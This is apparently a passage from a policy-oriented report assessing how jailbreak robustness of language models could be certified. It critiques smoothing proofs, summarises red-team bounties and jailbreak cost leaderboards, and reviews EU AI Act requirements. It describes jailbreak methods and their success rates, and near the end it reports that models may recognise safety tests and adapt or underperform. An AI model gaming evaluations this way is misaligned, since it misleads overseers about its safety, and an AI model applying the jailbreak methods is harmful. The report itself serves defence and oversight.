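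A regulator should be suspicious of that last figure, because the formula requires ε to hold for each attack string separately, whereas the measured success rate is an average over many strings. Suppose that 95 out of 100 strings always fail after six changes and the other five always work. The average success rate is still 5%, but an attacker would look for one of those five strings, and the vote does nothing against them, however many copies it uses.

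The revised certificate can also go out of date when someone invents a better attack, because ε comes from measurements of existing ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and caution that their curves may not apply to other attacks or models. Their proof is sound as a calculation, but it predicts a success rate from a record of past attacks.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

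Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, tried to avoid assumptions about how attacks behave. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides random tokens in the user's text instead of scrambling characters, and leaves the developer's instructions intact. It records whether the model would refuse, repeats this many times with different tokens hidden, and takes a majority vote. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, to recognise harmful requests from the remaining fragments.

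When the model received 70% of the user's tokens, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rate of TAP, which rewords requests, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. Both attacks are older than the defence, so neither was designed to defeat it.

It is less clear how much usefulness the model lost. The paper reports that accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% without the defence to 94.1% with it, and describes this measure as performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. However, another table in the paper gives an MMLU score of 67.9% at the same setting.

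A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't match its proof. If an attacker changes some tokens, every copy in which all of those tokens are hidden stays the same. Let ρ be the share of such copies. In the worst case, the attacker controls the model's answer in all the others. The proof correctly derives that the winning answer is safe only if its lead in the original vote is greater than 2 − 2ρ. But the theorem gives the condition as 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet, and the certification program uses the theorem's condition.

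At the recommended setting, this error removes the guarantee. A single changed token is hidden in 30% of copies, so ρ is 0.3 and the correct condition requires a lead of 1.4, but the largest possible lead is 1, when every copy gets the same answer.

A simple example confirms this. A hypothetical model refuses every harmful request unless it sees one secret word. On the original request its lead is 1, and the published condition requires only 0.4, so the program certifies it against one changed token. The attacker then inserts the secret word, which is visible in 70% of copies, and wins the vote.

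The reported radii are too large even by the published condition. If all 100,000 copies in a test agreed, that condition could certify at most seven changed tokens at this setting, but the paper reports an average of 14.6 against GCG.

Hiding more of the text would make a valid certificate possible. If the model saw only 10% of the user's tokens, the correct condition could certify up to six changed tokens. At that setting, though, the model scored 34% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%. Cheng and colleagues used about 450 hours of graphics processor time for their full set of certification tests, so a regulator would need a lot of computing time to get a small guarantee.

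The fall to 1.2% does not depend on the proof and may well be real, but it is the same kind of evidence that developers had for the twelve defences before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

### Guarantees for a whole conversation

All of these certificates cover a single prompt. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, show how quickly a guarantee weakens over a conversation. Suppose that each turn is certified to be safe with a probability of at least 0.95, whatever has happened before. The probability that every turn is safe is then at least 0.95 multiplied by itself once per turn:

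| Turns | Guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

A regulator who required a 0.9 probability that every turn in a conversation is safe could allow only two turns. To allow twenty, each turn would have to be safe with a probability of about 0.995.

Liu and colleagues try to improve on this by converting each conversation so far into a list of numbers and grouping similar conversations together. The method uses one safety figure for turns that stay within a group and another for turns that switch groups. In their example, 17 of 20 turns stay within a group and are each 98% safe, while the other three switch groups and are each 70% safe. Multiplying the figures for all 20 turns gives 24%, compared with 12% if every turn were 90% safe.

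The comparison is not quite fair, because the worst turn cannot be 90% safe if some turns are only 70% safe. The improvement also depends on the attacker switching groups just three times. An attacker who knew that switching was risky for the model would switch more often.

The method's other idea, safety persistence, measures how far a conversation is from becoming unsafe and defines β as the probability that a turn is safe and preserves most of that distance. The guarantee for k turns is β^k. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability that a turn is safe. But β cannot be greater than p, because every turn that counts towards β must also be safe. For Llama 2 they estimated β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, a difference that can only come from estimation error.

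The paper's best figures combine the two ideas. The combined formula multiplies the group calculation by β once for every switch, so it cannot give a higher result than the group calculation alone. Yet for five turns with Llama 2, the paper reports 36% for the combination and 34% for the groups.

The rules for multiplying these probabilities are proved, but the probabilities are estimated from samples. The researchers used about 100 samples per group to estimate the safety of staying in a group, the safety of switching, β, and the loss of distance allowed each turn. Even if all 100 samples were safe, a tester could claim only 97% safety per turn with 95% confidence, which shrinks to 74% over ten turns. The definitions are also based on the worst conversation and message, and random samples are unlikely to include either. The groups come from 500 harmless conversations, which may look nothing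 like an attack.

The paper compares its certified figures with tests in which the requests became gradually more harmful:

| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Safe in tests, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Safe in tests, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
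| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

Liu and colleagues take the gap between the columns as confirmation that the bounds hold. But the test was weak because it used scripts written in advance to imitate Crescendo, an attack that adjusts each message to the model's last response. According to the same paper, the real Crescendo succeeds almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns.

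### Attacks that rephrase the request

An attack that almost always succeeds does not contradict a certificate of 32%, because the certificate covers only edits of up to five characters to each message. The paper gives "lok" for "lock" as an example. Raising the limit to seven characters lowers Llama 2's five-turn figure from 36% to 24%, and rewording a sentence usually changes far more than seven. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring changes in meaning instead, but that would require a single-turn certificate that covers such changes, which they do not have.

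Most known jailbreaks lie outside the certified sets. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 34 attacks in *SoK*. Of these, 23 work on the prompt as a whole, for example by rewording it, inventing a story around it or spreading it over several turns. Only eight work purely on individual tokens or characters.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, tested both of the 2023 defences against attacks of this kind. They ran PAIR directly against each defended model so that it could adapt to the defence. They also used AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies, but developed those prompts on undefended models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

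| Model | PAIR, no defence | Adaptive PAIR, SmoothLLM | Adaptive PAIR, erase-and-check | AutoDAN-Turbo, erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 60% | 12% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 28% | 6% | 34% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 8% | 2% | 14% |

Erase-and-check did well against PAIR, but its certificate does not account for this result because it does not cover reworded requests. The defence also made GPT-3.5 less useful to ordinary users. The model followed 63% of harmless instructions correctly without a defence, 47% with erase-and-check and 44% with SmoothLLM.

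Lin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their defence, which scrambles each copy of the prompt, has a program correct or paraphrase it, and then takes a vote. With ten copies, the vote succeeds at least 95% of the time if the model refuses each altered copy with a probability of at least 89%. The theorem assumes this refusal rate, but a regulator needs to know whether the model will reach it against a new attack. Adaptive PAIR succeeded 22% of the time against the best version of this defence on Vicuna and 16% of the time on GPT-3.5.

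The language models in all of these certification studies date from 2024 or earlier. Xu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, but without certified defences. An attack that uses the model's word probabilities to optimise its prompt succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request as a harmless task such as writing code, succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.5% of the time. Ordinary safety training had already stopped most attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet of the kind that certificates come closest to covering, but ReNeLLM, which no certificate covers, still usually worked.

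## Red teaming of frontier-model safeguards

No certificate yet covers a reworded request, so the best evidence about the strongest commercial chatbots comes from people who try to break their safeguards. Testers focus on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because a successful attack there could do the most harm. They report results in hours of work, numbers of attempts or dollars, and a regulator could in principle put any of these on a certificate.

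### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built around its chatbot, Claude. It consists of two filters, both language models. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the chatbot's response as it appears and, after every token, predicts whether the complete response will be harmful. If the predicted risk crosses a threshold, the filter stops the response, even mid-sentence.

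The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes sample conversations on each topic, and other programs disguise them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. The filters are trained on these examples. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

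The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur cannot tell whether an answer is correct, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak through HackerOne, which runs such bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and roughly 183 actively took part. Participants knew how the system was built and had to get it to answer ten weapons-related questions. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

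A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the responses of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as a typical unguarded response. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's to pass, no report passed on more than five.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours red teaming (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or only about 26 hours per active participant. The estimate comes from usage logs, adjusted to match the hours participants reported, and may be too high.

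The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is a serious flaw in a product and also makes jailbreaks much easier to block. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, those tests covered only chemical weapons. The thousands of hours of human red teaming were spent on the prototype, and no human red team attacked the improved version.

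The grading also had weaknesses. The most successful participants mostly exploited the checklist, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that collected points through their length. The results may therefore overstate how much dangerous information they obtained. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had triggered. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a failure of the filters. A regulator certifying the whole product would have to count it, since an attacker can use a bug as easily as a weak filter.

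### A cheaper successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of red teaming a version of the old design that was fit for everyday use. In 695,000 attempts, red teamers found 13 "high-risk" weaknesses, meaning attacks that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the attacks worked on all eight, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The 2025 prototype of the two-filter design had looked unbreakable partly because it refused so many requests.

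The new design judges each response together with its prompt, which makes coded language easier to spot. To save computing, a small calculation called a linear probe first screens every conversation. It uses numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its response, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger filter, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to stop the response.

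Cunningham and colleagues tested two intermediate designs along the way:

| System | Attempts in the bounty | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
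| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then large filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk weakness, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The saving in computing is large and easy to check. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because one weakness is too few to rank systems by. If the final system were as easy to break as the old design, 198,000 attempts would turn up one weakness or none about 12% of the time. If it were no better than the design in the third row, the figure would be about 48%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but red-teaming attempts are not, so the uncertainty is larger.

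The tests differed in other ways. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, and the four systems guarded three different Claude models. Although the participants were outsiders, Anthropic set the questions, graded the answers and wrote up the results, so the evidence still comes from the developer.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Government specialists have had more success than bounty participants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

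The Institute's best-known figure comes from comparing two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting the second to do so took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and similar measures at other companies.

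A comparison of two systems can't establish a trend. The Institute doesn't name them, so some of the difference may be due to the developers rather than to progress over time. It also stresses that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and experts could break the same model much faster when they asked about something other than biology. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any filters.

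Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Seven hours is far less than the thousands that Anthropic reported. The systems probably differed in strictness, and the 2025 prototype was exceptionally strict. Even so, a total of hours means little without knowing who worked them, because a hundred people who each give up after a day may find less than one expert who works for a week.

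### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, has tried to express robustness in dollars. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 simple jailbreaking techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, along with 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

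They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 more, and then on a full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that field.

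| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The first two prices are averages, calculated by dividing the total cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, the whole search cost about $3,700.

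No such average exists for a model that never broke, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three, which puts an upper limit of about three in 1,000 on the share of combinations that work. An attacker should then expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works, and multiplying that number by the cost of each trial gives a minimum price.

This bound applies only to someone who picks combinations at random from this collection, which an attacker with good instincts would not do. Even a success rate of three in 1,000 would leave about 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

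### One safeguard, several prices

Timm and colleagues also calculated a more realistic price, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure that it is reliable. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. Survivors face a longer test of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

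price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose each request costs ten cents, the first test takes 8 requests, the second takes 95, and 10% of combinations pass the first. The attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination. If one combination in 50 passes both tests, the expected cost of finding one is 50 × 17.5 × $0.10, or $87.50. The correction raises this estimate when the successful combinations are variations on one trick, because a model with one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten different ones.

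The estimated cost of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on the method used to measure it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives three figures for Grok 4.5's safeguard against cyberattacks, all from the same week. By one method, breaking it cost $24, less than in any other field. By a more realistic method, it cost $206, the most of the four fields in which random search broke the model. For an attacker who skips the short first test, it cost $954.

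The order of the four models is much more stable. Changing the assumptions about the first test moved Grok 4.5's typical price between $120 and $925, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues give the same lower bound of $14,200 for every model and field in which random search found nothing, even for an attacker who skips the first test. By their formula, the bound should vary with each company's prices and rise when the attacker tests less efficiently, so it is best read as a rough indication that these models were much harder to break.

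The gap of more than a hundredfold also disappears in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement says a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every field. The technical report contradicts this, since even the expert combinations included no universal biological jailbreak for that model.

### What the price leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, the kind that defeated most of the academic defences re-tested in 2025. They left these for a later edition because running them on hundreds of requests would be too expensive. A determined attacker has only one target and can afford them, so a model that did well on the leaderboard has not yet been tested against the most dangerous attackers.

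The price covers only the fee for using the model. It leaves out the attacker's time, the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and the risk that the company will notice and close the account. These omissions make an attack look cheaper than it would be for a beginner.

Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, either, even though jailbreaks can make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so a regulator should not count on the loss as protection.

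The automatic grader also missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, and a third of those in biology. It rarely counted a failed jailbreak as successful, so the true numbers for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably higher than the table shows.

### Could a regulator certify the cost to break?

A certificate needs a unit that means the same thing for every product. Dollars are unsuitable because the cost of an attack depends on what the company charges. If the company halves its fees, that cost also halves, though the safeguard has not changed. *TRACE* (2026) uses a ratio instead. It divides the average effort spent on each request by the share of requests that succeed, then divides the result by the same figure for the model without its defence. If an attacker needs 400 queries per success against the guarded model and 25 against the unguarded one, the defence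 scores 16. The ratio has no currency unit, but for most commercial systems only the developer has an unguarded version to test.

Other organisations use different units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average for the first model and 18 for the second. But a successful try produces one harmful answer, not a universal jailbreak, so nobody can convert these figures into FAR.AI's dollar amounts. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index that rewards models for answering harmless questions as well as for refusing harmful ones.

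Results must also be repeatable, and small changes in how a company sets up a model can change them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack and the model fixed and changed only the standing instructions describing the chatbot's personality. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 58% in one case and fell from 54% to 2% in another. They used small, older models without filters, so the best commercial systems may vary less. A certificate would still have to specify the exact set-up, and a business that gave the same chatbot a new personality would need to know whether the certificate still applied.

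FAR.AI's method is easier to repeat than a bounty because a program can run the same combinations again. The public version of the report omits details that could help attackers, but governments, AI companies and established security researchers can ask for the full version, so a regulator could check the result even though the public could not. The developer could also use the full version to train its model to resist those exact combinations without making it much safer against others, so the tester would need new attacks for each test.

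Skill makes an even larger difference. Random combinations broke Grok 4.5 in at least one field 6% of the time, while combinations by FAR.AI's expert did so 77% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 2% and 46%. Both expert results came from one person, who had not tailored the attacks to either model. A certificate that a model "withstood 500 expert attacks" would therefore depend heavily on which expert the tester had hired.

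Kaur suggested checking whether a red team can detect a known weakness before trusting its failure to find others, and the two weaker models on the leaderboard provide that check. The same 1,500 attacks broke those models hundreds of times but never broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their success against the weaker models shows that the attacks were not useless, but not that they were strong enough to find the subtler weaknesses a better-defended model might have.

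Testers' access also varies. Bounty participants had a description of Anthropic's filters, the UK Institute works with the companies it tests, and FAR.AI used the same paid service as any customer. Independent researchers often have less access. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company, even though companies can usually fix problems they know about. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has a stake in the issue, but the complaint is relevant to any certificate that relies on outsiders to report new attacks.

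### How quickly the figures age

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The expert's ten universal jailbreaks for biology did not work on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other fields it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A certificate based on Grok 4.3 would have understated Grok 4.5's robustness in biology and overstated it in the fields where Grok 4.5 had more jailbreaks. By November, Gray Swan was listing newer models from Google and OpenAI.

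Automated attacks have since got past safeguards that had withstood long human testing, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge for one of Anthropic's designs. Once software does most of the attacking, the number of expert hours a safeguard withstood no longer indicates how much protection it gives.

FAR.AI says that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". It proposes the test as a minimum standard, which governments could require in public procurement or use to decide which models need closer examination. This use is sensible because a jailbreak that costs $58 is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, describes version 0.5 of its jailbreak test as a draft for checking the method, though it designed the framework to support companies' compliance documents.

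Any of these tests could also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and refuses more often than it would in ordinary use. The UK Institute reports that models can sometimes tell a test from real use and that some can deliberately underperform when told to, but at the time of its report it had not found one doing so unprompted. In December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI finds its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Testers can reduce the risk by making their requests look like ordinary traffic, but this is difficult when they must ask for help making a weapon.

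## The EU AI Act

FAR.AI suggested that governments could adopt its jailbreak test as a minimum standard. The European Union's AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most powerful AI models but does not prescribe a particular test. It also requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in surgery or hiring, to resist attack, but mostly lets their developers choose how to show this. The Act neither requires nor favors a mathematical proof of robustness for either group.

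### What high-risk systems must withstand

Examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that scores exams or sorts job applications, safety components in transport networks, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act turned some ethical principles for AI into binding requirements for these systems.

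The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, deals with accidents and attacks separately. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup systems. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article also calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

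That description sets no limit on how much an attacker may change an input, so it includes stickers on a sign as well as tiny changes to pixels. A certified radius covers only some of these changes. Article 15 does not require that every attack fail, so a developer can argue that a system has an appropriate level of security even though some attackers could defeat it. The article sets no numerical threshold for judging that argument.

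Article 15 requires developers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested it. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Lawmakers apparently had measured performance in mind, but the wording does not prevent a developer from submitting a proof of robustness.

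Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity. This matters in practice because separate groups are writing the standards for robustness and cybersecurity, and some of the Act's shortcuts to compliance apply only to cybersecurity.

### Who checks the evidence

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses the system alone. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

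The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the existing procedure for that product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. The manufacturer may still choose self-assessment if the product's own law allows it under harmonised standards and the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk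 systems.

For many high-risk systems, no outsider has to examine a proof or a red-team report before the system goes on sale. An authority may ask for these documents later, perhaps after a successful attack.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that a notified body can get access to the data and the model and call for additional evidence. Access to the model would let it repeat a formal verification. However, notified bodies have an agreed, systematic method for assessing ordinary software but not for assessing AI. Locherer and colleagues also cite a warning that there may be too few notified bodies for AI safety components.

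Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act's reliance on existing product procedures. Whether AI in a product counts as high-risk depends on whether that product already needed an outside assessment, and legislators made those decisions without considering risks specific to AI. A product that posed little danger before may therefore escape the high-risk rules even if an attacker could easily fool its new AI component.

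Cars are an even larger exception. Research on adversarial examples often uses road sign classifiers, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that no conformity assessment under the Act currently applies to vehicles. They belong to a group of products whose own laws are supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements later. Aircraft are also in this group, which is why EASA is drafting separate rules. The Omnibus has moved machinery into the group too.

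### Three ways to earn a presumption

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. This applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 42, a system certified under a recognised European cybersecurity scheme is likewise presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them.

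The European Parliament and Council added a third route through the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's relevant conditions is now "deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus's preamble limits this to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity.

An authority should therefore check whether the declaration covers adversarial examples. Encryption and timely software updates protect a camera from many intruders, but they do not stop someone putting a misleading pattern in front of it.

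### The standards on proof and testing

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a standard on proof in 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, which explains how to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Following it is voluntary and earns no presumption of conformity under the Act. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the EU had by then adopted only one international document on robustness, the first part of the same series. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for most of the Act's technical standards, list that part in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) as a technical report giving background on existing methods.

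The third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) describes the two approaches as complementary. Formal methods can show that a network performs well under small variations around given conditions, while statistical tests can explore a much wider range of conditions.

Under the draft, a developer must specify the disturbances the network should withstand, then set thresholds and justify them. Testers measure the effect of each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Once the network is in use, the developer must regularly collect new data and check it against the same thresholds, more often for riskier applications.

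The draft also recommends statistical tests when a developer moves a network to different hardware or changes the precision of its arithmetic. These tests would catch ordinary rounding problems but would probably miss a network that a supplier had designed to misbehave only on rare inputs.

The Act leaves robustness thresholds to the developer. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that a robustness assessment has to fit the system's purpose and surroundings, and that even small changes in operating conditions can call for a very different evaluation. A single threshold for all high-risk systems would be hard to defend, but without one, two developers could choose very different thresholds for similar products.

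The European standard on robustness has fallen behind. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together, and the comment period on an early version closed in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN's project page, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, recorded the start of work on a separate robustness standard, EN 18229-5. DIN lists another new project for accuracy. The old joint draft still has "accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract on DIN's site is now about transparency.

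### What the cybersecurity draft contains

The cybersecurity standard, the one that deals with adversarial examples, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, was written to support the part of Article 15 on attacks. It states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and aims instead for proportionate protection based on evidence.

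Its contents list includes adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red teaming, acceptance criteria and the stages at which to repeat tests, but has no separate heading for formal verification. It also has no "normative references" (other standards that users must apply with it), so developers can follow it without using ISO/IEC 24029-2. If a recommended technique is not reasonably attainable, they may use another and justify the choice in their technical documentation.

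The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition is close to the threat model behind smoothing certificates but narrower than the description in Article 15. The draft's separate definition of model evasion does not mention size, so the standard can still cover large changes. A developer who tested only small perturbations would be relying on the narrower definition.

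The clauses on red teaming and acceptance criteria start on the same page as two other clauses, so neither can be long. They are unlikely to contain detailed pass marks for different kinds of system.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC had decided to let AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments on a standard that skips the vote have to wait for its next version. A weak test requirement could therefore be published unchanged even if an expert spots it.

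### The postponed deadlines

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, only days before the original deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for general-purpose models kept their earlier dates.

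| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including adversarial testing of those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as hiring, biometrics and critical infrastructure |
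| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems sold to private customers may never have to comply. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment unless it significantly changes the design. An image classifier that went on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without any evidence that it meets Article 15.

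### When a change requires a new assessment

A system that has passed its assessment must be reassessed after a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change of purpose.

This rule only partly matches how technical evidence goes out of date. Retraining a network voids a formal proof or a smoothing certificate, but the provider needs a new legal assessment only if the change is substantial. A new operating system doesn't change the network's parameters but can still trigger a new assessment, which is sensible because the new software may carry out the arithmetic differently.

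The mismatch is greatest for systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 43 exempts changes from reassessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A network could update itself every night under such a plan. Its original proof would no longer apply after the first update, but the legal assessment would remain valid.

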